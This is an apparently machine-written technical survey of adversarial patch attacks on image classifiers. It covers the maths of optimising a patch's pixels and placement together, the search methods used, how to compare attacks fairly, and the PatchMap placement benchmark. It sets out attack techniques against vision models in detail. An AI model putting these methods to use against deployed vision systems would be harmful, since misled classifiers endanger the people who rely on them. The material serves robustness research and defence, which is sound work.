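# Adversarial attacks that optimise a perturbation's content and placement together

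## Adversarial patches and the ways they can be placed

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker replaces, or blends with new ones, to make a computer-vision model give a wrong answer. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it as a sticker and put it where a camera will photograph it. In both cases, the attacker chooses the patch's content (its pixel values) and its placement (its position, rotation and scale in the image).

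The usual target is an image classifier, a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns 1,000 probabilities, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how its probabilities would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change make up the gradient, and many attacks work by following it.

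An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The best-known kind spreads faint noise over the whole image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an ImageNet classifier's answer by shifting every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explained that these tiny changes add up because they all push the output in the same direction and an image has many pixels.

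A patch attack changes only a small part of an image, but it can change those pixels by any amount. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, or about 2% of the pixels. A person sees such a patch at once. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a study of defences for current image models, stresses that patches are practical because the attacker needs no control over the rest of the image and can use a printed sticker.

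### Combining the patch with the image

One formula describes nearly all of these attacks:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, an array with one number between 0 and 1 for each colour channel of each pixel. The array p holds the patch's content, padded with zeros to the size of the image. The mask m, also the size of the image, sets which pixels the patch covers and how strongly. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and x′ is the image that goes into the classifier.

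Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the patch has values of 0.2, 0.0 and 1.0 at the same position. Outside the patch, the mask is 0 and the pixel keeps its colour. Under an opaque patch, the mask is 1 and the pixel takes the patch's values. With a half-transparent mask of 0.5, each channel is the average of the two, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Karmon and colleagues allowed only masks of 0 and 1, but Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, let the mask take any value in between, so that a single blending weight sets the patch's transparency.

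Whole-image noise follows a simpler rule, x′ = x + δ, where every entry of δ is small, so the original picture remains visible. An opaque patch hides what it covers, which makes the effect of position harder to study, because a patch over the middle of a dog may cause an error merely by hiding the dog. Researchers often guard against this by keeping the patch away from the object. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) placed 8 by 8 pixel patches on 32 by 32 pixel images and excluded them from the central 10 by 10 pixels.

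### Moving, turning and resizing the patch

To move a patch, an attacker could simply copy its pixels to new coordinates. A small matrix does the same job more flexibly. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, described the version that patch attacks later borrowed, and *Probabilistic Spatial Transformer Networks* (2020) writes out its entries for rotation, uniform scaling and shifting:

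```
[ s·cos α   −s·sin α   t_x ]
[ s·sin α    s·cos α   t_y ]
```

The angle α controls rotation, s controls scale, and t_x and t_y control the shift. Coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, with 0 at the centre. The matrix maps backwards, from a point (u, v) in the finished image to the point (u′, v′) in the padded patch array that supplies its colour.

u′ = s·cos α·u − s·sin α·v + t_x
v′ = s·sin α·u + s·cos α·v + t_y

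Suppose the pattern is centred in its array. With no rotation, s = 1, t_x = −0.5 and t_y = 0, the point u = 0.5 in the finished image takes its value from u′ = 0, the middle of the pattern, so the negative t_x moves the patch right by a quarter of the image's width. With s = 2 and no rotation or shift, the point u = 0.25 takes its value from u′ = 0.5, so the patch appears at half size. With α at 90 degrees, s = 1 and no shift, the equations become u′ = −v and v′ = u, which rotate the patch by a quarter turn.

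The matrix entries also interact. If t_x stays at −0.5 while s goes from 1 to 2, the patch shrinks and its centre moves from 0.5 to 0.25. Centring the half-size patch at 0.5 requires a t_x of −1. A search that adjusts the raw matrix entries therefore changes scale and position at once, even though they are separate choices in principle.

The same matrix has to act on both the mask and the pattern. If only the mask moved, it would expose a different part of the pattern at each position. Li and Ji use only shifts, while Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) add rotation in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*. Since the point (u′, v′) usually falls between pixels, the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, which also lets an attacker compute gradients with respect to the placement.

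### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. Both commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a label. The loss on the true label is about 0.1 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss on the chosen one.

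Patches also differ in how many images they have to work on. An attacker tailors an image-specific patch to one picture, while a universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Someone printing a sticker normally needs a universal patch. Universal patches are harder to make, and Rao and colleagues used image-specific patches in their experiments because these are the stronger attack. The distinction also matters for placement, since the best position on one photograph may be a poor one on the next.

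NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the standard terms for an attacker's knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. The label alone gives the attacker much less information. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker without access to the target can also compute a patch on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, and hope that the patch transfers to the target.

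These distinctions now apply beyond classifiers. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack models that answer questions about images, using only the models' text answers. They write that, without gradients, it is difficult to determine both where and how to perturb the image.

### Measuring success

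The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds. Robust test error, which Rao and colleagues use, is the share of all test images that the model gets wrong either without the attack or under it. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and a patch makes it wrong on 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is 80%, but the robust test error is 82% because it also counts the 100 images the model already had wrong. If e is the error without an attack and a is the success rate of an untargeted attack, robust test error equals e + (1 − e)·a. A poor classifier can therefore have a high robust test error even against a weak attack.

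Studies define success very differently. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), which provides ten ready-made patches for testing models, counts only images that the model assigns to the intended class. Karmon and colleagues reported several criteria for universal patches with ordinary, displayable colours, tested on 100 images not used in training. The model gave the target class a probability of at least 0.9 in 28.3% of attempts, ranked it first in 74.1%, and stopped predicting the original class in 78.9%. Comparing the lowest of these figures with another study's untargeted rate would reveal very little about the two attacks.

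The number of attempts also affects an attack's measured success. Rao and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful if any one of several restarts succeeds. Against one of their hardened models, an attack with randomly placed patches produced a robust test error of 18.1% with 3 restarts and 33.0% with 30. Each restart also drew a new random position, so part of that rise may come from trying more positions. An attack that searches over placement similarly tries extra positions, so a fair comparison has to give the fixed-position attack an equal number of attempts.

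### Random placement and small patches

The earliest well-known patch attack treated placement as a variation the patch had to withstand. It used expectation over transformation, a method Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make altered objects that would mislead a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker picks a distribution of transformations, such as rotations, shifts and changes of lighting, and optimises the average result over that distribution. In practice, the program draws new random transformations at each step and follows the gradient for those. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

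Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied the idea to a patch. They wrote A(p, x, l, t) for the image that results from applying transformations t to patch p and putting it on image x at location l, and they looked for the content that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over random images, locations, rotations and scales. The placement appears in the formula, but the attacker never chooses it. In their demonstration a classifier reported a banana on a table with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed patch beside the banana, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. They also tested patches on a model that they had left out of training, and used a photograph of a real toaster as a control. The control did relatively poorly, so the effect was not just that of adding a picture of the target.

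Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of transformations. Brown and colleagues likewise needed much larger patches to work across images and locations than an attack on one image at one location requires. Karmon and colleagues interpreted those results as showing that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

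Karmon and colleagues instead optimised their 2% patches for a single image and a single location, near the corners to avoid covering the main object. When pixel values could go beyond the displayable range, 79% of the attempts reached the target class with at least 90% confidence. But shifting a patch by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original class with high confidence. To get patches that still worked when moved, they too trained over random images and locations.

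Brown and colleagues proposed that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object, so the rest of the scene has little effect on the output. Karmon and colleagues disagreed. They tested the idea by computing which pixels would have to change to undo the error, and in some images those pixels lay mostly outside the patch. This result counts against the simplest version of the salience account but does not refute it, because the pixels that most easily correct an error need not be the ones that caused it. If the surroundings do matter this much, the patch's position should matter too.

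Many early attacks put the patch at a preset corner or at the centre of the object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) remarks that this choice implicitly assumed that position made little difference. According to Li and Ji, both usual approaches have a weakness, since patches made for a fixed position do badly elsewhere and patches trained for random positions are less effective than those made for one position. Li and Ji instead optimised the patch's content and placement jointly.

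*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that take infrared images, acknowledges that a patch's effect can vary substantially with position, but avoids optimising position and content together because of the added complexity. Instead, the attacker first tries a plain grey square at five positions along each edge of the image, keeps the position where it does the most damage, and then optimises the content there. Li and Ji had already criticised an earlier method of this type because the best position for a grey square may not be the best one for the finished pattern. How often that happens, and how much it weakens the attack, are empirical questions. So is the broader question of how much an attacker gains by choosing the placement as well as the content, given the same patch size and computing budget.

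## Mathematical analysis of searching content and placement together

Let L(p, θ) be the score an attacker gets from a patch with content p and placement θ. In an untargeted attack, this is the cross-entropy loss on the true label. A fixed-position attack chooses a placement θ₀ in advance and looks for the content that scores highest there:

F(θ₀) = max over p of L(p, θ₀)

Joint optimisation searches over both variables:

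J = max over p and θ of L(p, θ)

Rao and colleagues pose the problem this way for a single image, with the mask in the role of θ.

### What the optimum guarantees

J is never below F(θ₀), because the joint problem includes the option of pasting the best content for θ₀ at θ₀. J is the largest value of F over all placements, so the gain J − F(θ₀) is zero if θ₀ is a best placement and positive otherwise.

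Similar reasoning applies to expectation over transformation. Write E_θ for the average over randomly drawn placements. Then

max_p E_θ[L(p, θ)] ≤ E_θ[max_p L(p, θ)] ≤ J

The left-hand inequality holds because, for any content p and placement θ, L(p, θ) is at most the score of the best content for θ. Averaging over placements preserves this inequality for every p, including the p with the best average. The right-hand inequality holds because the middle term is an average of values of F, none of which exceeds J.

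The left-hand term is the average score of a single pattern used at every placement. The middle term is the average score of an attacker who gets a random placement and then makes content for it. The inequality between these terms fits Li and Ji's observation that patches trained for random positions are weaker than patches made for one position. But the inequality only compares averages, so at a bad position even the best content can score less than the single pattern's average.

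With a universal patch, it also matters whether the attacker can choose a new placement for each image. Writing E_x for the average over images, the same argument gives

max_{p,θ} E_x[L] ≤ max_p E_x[max_θ L] ≤ E_x[max_{p,θ} L]

The middle term describes an attacker who has printed one sticker but chooses its position separately for each scene. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) study a similar problem in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, where an attacking drone carries a patch in front of another drone that is following a person. They optimise one pattern and several placements, one for each false position of the person that they want the victim's network to output.

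These inequalities do not give the size of the gain, which can be zero. If a patch scored the same at every placement, J, F(θ₀) and the expectation-over-transformation score would all be equal. A higher loss also need not produce more errors. If the model already gives a wrong answer, raising the loss from 3 to 5 leaves the attack success rate unchanged.

The inequalities also apply to exact maxima, which a real search can miss. Rao and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier for CIFAR10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. With 50 steps and 3 restarts, random positions gave a robust test error of 99.7%, and searching for a good position gave 99.6%. The difference is only one image in 1,000, but searching could not have given the lower error if both attacks had found the exact maxima.

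### A two-by-two example

Suppose an attacker has only two patterns, A and B, and two positions.

| Content | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The joint optimum is 0.9, with B at position 2. B also has the highest average score across positions, 0.55. An attacker who picks the best content for each position scores 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.7, so the chain of inequalities becomes 0.55 ≤ 0.7 ≤ 0.9. An attack fixed at position 1 scores at most 0.5, which is less than B's average.

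An alternating search updates content and position in turn, holding one fixed while it changes the other. If it starts with content A at position 1, the score is 0.5. Switching to B would lower the score to 0.2, and moving A to position 2 would lower it to 0.3, so the search stops at 0.5. Changing both at once would have raised the score to 0.9.

*Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) calls such a pair a bistable point, meaning that each variable is the best choice given the other. The global optimum is always a bistable point, but this table has two such points, and an alternating search stops at whichever one it reaches.

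Restarting the search from different positions improves the chance of finding the optimum. If every round begins with the choice of content, a search that starts at position 1 ends at 0.5 and one that starts at position 2 ends at 0.9. Three random starts therefore all miss the optimum with probability 1/8. On a real image, the share of good starting points may be far below half, and the attacker does not know what that share is.

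A two-stage search that uses a grey square to pick the position, then optimises the content, can fail on the same table. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) searched the whole image this way in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. If the grey square scored 0.2 at position 1 and 0.1 at position 2, the search would choose position 1 and finish at 0.5.

The attacker could also train one pattern for random positions and then search for its best position. That would succeed here, because B has the best average and scores 0.9 at position 2. But if there were also a pattern C that scored 0.6 at both positions, training would choose C for its higher average, and changing its position would not improve its score.

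The grey-square search fails only if the best position depends on the content. If one position were best for every pattern, a grey square would find it, and the search would reach J by optimising the content there. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tested for this dependence in face recognition by making patches at set positions and then trying the finished patterns all over the permitted parts of the face. They found that the positions that still worked clustered around the original one, and concluded that alternating search is not optimal. Their test explains how a finished pattern can keep a search near its original position, but it does not show how much better a new pattern would have done elsewhere.

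Rao and colleagues alternate between updating the patch's content and moving it. In each round, they change the pixels by one gradient step, then try shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. They keep the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch in place if none raises it. The content therefore has less time to adapt to one location than if it were finished before the patch moved, but two-pixel shifts still cannot carry the patch across a wide area of lower loss.

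### The cost of trying every position

An attacker can avoid the trap by making new content at every position and keeping the best result. In the example, this gives 0.5 at position 1 and 0.9 at position 2, so the attacker keeps 0.9. The method works for any table as long as the content search finds the best content at each position, because J is the largest value of F. Wu and colleagues considered this method but rejected it because it would be "quite slow".

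On an image of W by H pixels, a patch of w by h pixels has (W − w + 1)(H − h + 1) whole-pixel positions. Wu and colleagues used face images of 224 by 224 pixels and, in one version, patches of 70 by 70, which gives 155 × 155 = 24,025 positions. At 50 gradient steps per position, a full search takes about 1.2 million steps for one image. Trying only every fifth pixel leaves 961 positions and 48,050 steps. A grey-square search over the same 961 positions needs 961 forward passes (runs of the model on an image) and then 50 gradient steps. Wu and colleagues also tested a faster version that uses the image's gradient to pick 30 candidate positions for the grey rectangle.

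Small images have fewer positions to search. An 8 by 8 patch has 625 positions on a 32 by 32 image, and 336 remain after excluding those that overlap the central region that Rao and colleagues protect. An exhaustive search that optimises content for 100 steps at each of these would take 33,600 gradient steps. Rao and colleagues' full evaluation of the four-direction search ran 30 restarts of 100 steps and 3 restarts of 1,000, or 6,000 gradient steps, but testing four moves at every step brought the total to 30,000 forward passes. The exhaustive search would have needed 5.6 times as many gradient steps but only slightly more forward passes.

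Rotation and scale multiply these totals. With 36 angles and 10 sizes, every position becomes 360 placements.

### The gradient of position

Attackers can follow a gradient to optimise a patch's content, but pasting the patch at whole-pixel positions gives no useful gradient for its position. The program rounds the position to the nearest pixel, so moving the patch from 3.1 to 3.2 changes nothing and the derivative is zero. At 3.5 the patch jumps by a whole pixel, and the derivative does not exist.

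Bilinear sampling, the weighted average of the four nearest pixels, removes the jumps. In one dimension, a point u between pixels n and n + 1 gets the value

V(u) = (n + 1 − u)·U_n + (u − n)·U_{n+1}

where U_n is the patch's value at pixel n. The derivative with respect to u is U_{n+1} − U_n, the difference between the two neighbours. Suppose pixels 3 and 4 have values 0.2 and 0.8. At u = 3.25, bilinear sampling gives 0.35 with a slope of 0.6 per pixel, while rounding gives 0.2 with a slope of zero. The value of pixel 5 has no effect on either.

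The two-dimensional formula in Jaderberg and colleagues works the same way:

V(u, v) = Σ U_nm · max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|)

Here m and n are the column and row of a patch pixel. Any pixel at least one column or one row away gets a weight of zero.

To find how the loss changes with a shift t, the program multiplies the loss gradient at each image pixel by that pixel's own rate of change and adds up the results. For the pasting formula x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, with m again the mask, the rate of change is

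∂x′/∂t = (∂m/∂t) ⊙ (p − x) + m ⊙ (∂p/∂t)

The mask is constant inside the patch, so only the second term remains there, and it depends on differences between neighbouring patch pixels. Inside a plain grey square these differences are zero, so the whole position gradient comes from the edges.

This gradient describes the effect of moving the patch by a fraction of a pixel, so it gives no information about placing the patch in the opposite corner of the image. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls bilinear sampling "extremely local". It replaces the bilinear gradient with that of a line fitted through several randomly displaced samples, which let image-alignment searches converge from starting points further from the correct alignment. The paper found the problem to be worst when an image is shrunk a lot, because differences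 between adjacent pixels in the original no longer reflect how the small version changes. Attacks that scale down a patch should have the same difficulty.

The gradient can be misleading even over short distances. Karmon and colleagues' single-position patches could stop working when shifted by one pixel, so the loss around them must have changed sharply within the distance that bilinear sampling covers.

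### Searching by score alone

Experiments on a related problem suggest that this matters in practice. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched for combinations of rotation and shift that made a classifier fail, rotating the whole image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about 10% of the image's size. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 76.0% of unaltered images. Following the gradient for 200 steps lowered its accuracy to 63.1%. Keeping the worst of ten random combinations lowered it to 47.8%, and testing all 775 points on a grid lowered it to 31.4%. When they plotted the loss, they found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck.

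*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search works best, and found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images, and found that gradient search over camera roll often did worse than random sampling.

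These studies transformed whole images, so they are only indirect evidence about patches. But a patch's placement also has just a few variables, which makes a grid or random search practical. The patch's content has far too many variables for either method. An 8 by 8 colour patch has 192 values, and even two choices for each would give 2¹⁹² patterns.

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate solutions, alter and combine them, and retain those that score best. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) puts the coordinates of the patch's centre and the points of its outline into one list of numbers and evolves the whole list. Position and shape can then change in the same step, which an alternating search does not allow.

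Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, also need only scores. The attacker sets up a probability distribution q over placements, with adjustable parameters φ, and tries to raise the average score:

S(φ) = Σ_θ q(θ; φ)·L(p, θ)

Let ∇ denote the rate of change with respect to φ. The score at a given placement does not depend on φ, so only q changes. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇q = q·∇log q. Therefore

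∇S = Σ_θ L·∇q = Σ_θ q·L·∇log q = E_θ[L(p, θ)·∇log q(θ; φ)]

The last expression is an average over placements drawn from q, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing N placements, running the model on each and averaging L·∇log q. This doesn't require differentiating the model or the pasting step, so it works even when positions are whole pixels. The method is called the score-function estimator, and also the likelihood-ratio method or REINFORCE (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, 2019). *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that it is correct on average under suitable conditions, but individual estimates can vary widely.

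The two-by-two example shows both properties. For content B, let q be the probability of choosing position 2, starting at 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/q = 2 for position 2 and −1/(1 − q) = −2 for position 1. A draw of position 2 gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a draw of position 1 gives 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. The average of these estimates is 0.7, the true slope, but each estimate is far from it.

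Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score reduces this variation. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because ∇log q averages to zero. With a baseline of 0.55, the two draws give 0.35 × 2 and −0.35 × (−2), which both equal 0.7.

The variation in a policy-gradient estimate usually grows with the number of sampled variables, often in proportion, according to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). Policy gradient therefore suits a few placement variables better than thousands of pixel values. Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, use it only for placement. They draw location and rotation from a normal distribution and adjust its mean and spread by policy gradient, but train the network that produces the content with ordinary gradients.

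However, sampling does not remove the trap. With content A, the average estimate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which moves the search towards position 1. Sampling content and position independently can also fail. If the probabilities of B and position 2 both start at 0.5, both rise, but if they start at 0.1, both fall and the search moves towards A at position 1.

### A disagreement over the position gradient

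Yakura and colleagues used sampling because they considered the gradient of the affine parameters (the entries of the placement matrix) to be "almost zero". They reasoned that a very small change in a parameter does not move the patch, so the model's output stays the same. Two years later, Li and Ji trained the position through an affine transformation with bilinear sampling and reported a successful attack.

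The reasoning of Yakura and colleagues is correct for whole-pixel pasting. With bilinear sampling, however, a shift of a hundredth of a pixel changes the image by about a hundredth of the difference between neighbouring pixels. That change can still be tiny if neighbouring pixels are alike, as they often are in natural pictures and may be in the moth-like patches that Yakura and colleagues wanted.

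Li and Ji also had a different setup. They trained a generator, a network that produces content and a position for each image, so each update combined gradients from many images. The generator's raw output g becomes a coordinate through tanh(g/β), a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constant β sets how quickly the coordinate approaches those limits. The derivative of the coordinate with respect to g is

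(1 − tanh²(g/β))/β

When g = 500 and β = 100, the coordinate is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is about 0.0000018. Raising β to 3,000 increases the derivative to about 0.00032, which is 180 times larger.

Li and Ji saw this effect on face images with patches covering 5% of the pixels. At β = 100, the positions got stuck in the corners and the attack success rate was 15.6%. At β = 3,000, the rate was 88.4%. At β = 7,000, it was still 87.9%, even though most patches stayed close to the centre of the image. The centre of a face photograph may simply be a good position. Either way, successful training through the position gradient does not prove that training found much better positions.

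The two accounts are therefore compatible. A gradient exists under bilinear sampling, but it can be small and it covers only short distances. Hanfeld and colleagues compared two search methods in one setup. The first followed the gradient for content and placement together. The second, a hybrid, did the same and then refined the placement alone from 20 starting points, 19 of them random. The hybrid's final loss was 42% lower, meaning that the victim's output was closer to the attacker's target. It also took about 30 times as long, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation rather than the random restarts. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) applies the joint gradient step to several patches at once and makes small random changes to each placement matrix to stabilise the search.

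### Conditions for a fair comparison

A joint search can beat a fixed-position attack for reasons unrelated to position, the most obvious being a larger patch. If a large patch covers every pixel that a small one covers, an attacker working on a single image can reproduce the small patch exactly by giving the extra pixels their original colours. The best large patch is therefore at least as good as the best small one.

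A search that includes scale can change the perturbation's area as well as its position. Hanfeld and colleagues let the scale factor range from 0.3 to 0.5, so one placement can have 2.8 times the area of another. Their fixed-placement baseline keeps a random initial scale, so some of the benefit of optimising placement may come from size.

A similar proof covers opacity. With blending weight α, a pixel of original value x can take any value from (1 − α)x to (1 − α)x + α. For x = 0.8, this range is 0.4 to 0.9 when α = 0.5, and 0 to 1 when the patch is opaque. Raising α widens the range, so a more opaque patch can produce any result that a fainter one can. If a search can choose any α and visibility is not penalised, full opacity is among the best answers. Both proofs apply to image-specific patches. A universal patch cannot match the original colours of every image, so a larger or more opaque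 one is not guaranteed to do at least as well, though it will usually do better.

Both attacks also need the same permitted region, or the joint search can cause more errors simply by covering the object. Rao and colleagues saw accuracy drop significantly from occlusion when they did not protect the central region. A useful control is to paste a plain grey patch of the same size at the chosen position and count the errors it causes.

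The measured gain from joint optimisation also depends on the fixed position used for comparison, and using a single badly chosen corner can overstate how much position matters. In the two-by-two example, joint optimisation gains 0.4 over a fixed-position attack at position 1, nothing over one at position 2, and 0.2 over the average of the two.

An attack that searches over positions can succeed much more often than a fixed-position attack just because it makes more attempts. Suppose position has no effect, and each attempt on an image succeeds independently with probability 0.5. A fixed-position attack with one attempt succeeds 50% of the time, while a search that tries five positions and keeps the best succeeds 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

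Comparisons need to equalise forward passes as well as attempts, since testing a move also takes a forward pass. In one set of training experiments, Rao and colleagues gave every attack 50 forward passes. This allowed 50 content steps for the fixed-position attack, 25 for the search that tested one random move per step, and 10 for the search that tested all four directions.

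## Exhaustive placement tests with fixed patch content

An experimenter can isolate the effect of position by taking a finished patch, pasting it unchanged at every position on a grid and recording the model's output each time. Because this sweep tests every position, it finds the best one on the grid for that patch, whereas a search can get stuck at a local optimum. The sweep also shows how many other positions work.

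### PatchMap

In August 2025, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* introduced PatchMap, a public dataset of sweep results on ImageNet photographs. The sweeps used existing patches from ImageNet-Patch, a set of ten made by Pintor and colleagues. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels and aimed at a different class, such as plate, banana or electric guitar. Pintor and colleagues optimised each one on 20 photographs against three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). At each step, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. This method, called expectation over transformation, should help the finished patches remain effective when moved.

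The target in PatchMap is ResNet-50, a common image classifier that was not one of those three networks. The images are 224 by 224 pixels. The patch moves in steps of two pixels, which gives a grid of 112 by 112, or 12,544 positions. The researchers repeated the sweep with the patches shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels. They recorded the predicted class and the model's confidence for every position.

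The first version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* described a sweep of all ten patches over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. According to the journal version, published in December 2025, the first release covers only two patches, "Plate" and "Guitar", on 2,000 images. The researchers tried all ten patches only in a pilot on 50 images, where the share of images with at least one position that fooled the model ranged from 76% to 94%, depending on the patch. They kept Plate and Guitar because these had the highest shares, so the main results describe the two strongest patches of the ten.

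The pilot also tested every pixel position, and the researchers found that moving the patch in steps of two pixels lost no information. They attribute this to the network's first layer, which uses the same step size, but that alone would not make odd-numbered positions behave like even ones. A more likely reason is that Pintor and colleagues trained the patches at random positions.

The table gives attack success rates on ResNet-50. "Guided" is a placement rule based on image segmentation, and the last column is the share of the gap between random and best placement that this rule closes.

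| Patch | Size in pixels | Random position | Guided position | Best position | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 × 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% | 16% |
| Plate | 25 × 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% | 3% |
| Guitar | 50 × 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% | 6% |
| Guitar | 25 × 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% | 5% |

At 10 by 10 pixels, Plate still had a successful position on 69% of images and Guitar on 71%.

In the best-position figures, an image counts as fooled if any of thousands of positions works, while the random figures allow only one attempt. Comparing the two shows how common the vulnerable positions are. Let r be the share of positions at which the patch fools the model on a given image. The success rate of random placement is the average of r over all images, and the best-position rate is the share of images where r is above zero. Dividing the first by the second gives the average r among images that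 the patch can fool at all. This is 0.39/0.84, or 46%, for the full-size Plate, 34% for the full-size Guitar, and about 24% for both patches at 25 by 25 pixels. So on a typical vulnerable image, the large patches work over a wide area, and the smaller patches work over a smaller area.

Very different distributions could produce the same 46% average. If every vulnerable image had weak positions over 46% of its area, five random attempts would fool the model on 80% of all images. If instead 39% of images failed at every position and another 45% had one tiny weak spot each, five attempts would barely improve on 39%. The plotted distribution of r falls between these extremes. Guitar fools the model at one or more positions on more images than Plate does, but Plate works over most of the image area on more images.

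### Placing the patch with a segmentation model

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to, or as background. The PatchMap researchers used one called DeepLab-v3+ to choose a position without running the target classifier. If b(i, j) is the probability that pixel (i, j) is background, the rule picks the position with the largest total

Σ [1 − b(i, j)]

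where the sum runs over the pixels under the patch. A 50 by 50 patch lying wholly on an object, with a background probability of 0.1 at each pixel, scores 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250.

For the full-size Plate, the rule raises success by 7 percentage points over random placement, out of a possible 45. One reason for the shortfall is that when the object is larger than the patch, the formula gives many positions almost the same score, so the rule cannot distinguish a dog's head from its flank. The researchers found that most of the worst positions lay on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. The most vulnerable areas were distinctive parts such as the head.

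They also compared the rule with a fixed placement, the best of four preset offsets from the centre, which succeeded on 32% of images. Random placement succeeded more often, so the rule's benefit looks twice as large when measured against fixed placement. The abstract reports an improvement of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement. In the full-size Plate results for the four classifiers with ordinary training, the average gain is 13 points over fixed placement but only 6 over random. Including an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, lowers the average gain over random placement to 5 points.

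During peer review of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, one reviewer objected that random and fixed placement were weak baselines. The researchers replied that their placement rule involves no optimisation and should not be judged against methods that optimise. They estimated that the segmentation step adds about 40% to the running time, while an iterative attack can multiply it by ten to a thousand. The rule is therefore a fast starting point, but its results give little indication of how well a real position search would do.

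### Occlusion and adversarial effect

PatchMap counts any changed prediction as a success, whether or not the model answers "plate" or "guitar". It did not sweep a plain patch of the same size across the images, so its results don't show how much of the 84% comes from hiding the object. The guided rule has the same problem. It looks for the position that covers the most object, on the reasoning that covering important pixels should hurt the classifier, so occlusion could account for its entire 7-point gain.

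Results from Pintor and colleagues suggest that, on some models, few of the errors a patch causes are predictions of its target class. They placed their ten patches at random positions and counted how often each model predicted the target class. SqueezeNet, one of the networks used to make the patches, did so on 61% of images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did so on only 0.3%, although its accuracy still fell from 53.5% to 38.5%. The PatchMap researchers attacked a ResNet-50 trained by the same method, and the Plate patch at a random position changed 36% of its correct answers. Probably very few of the new answers were "plate".

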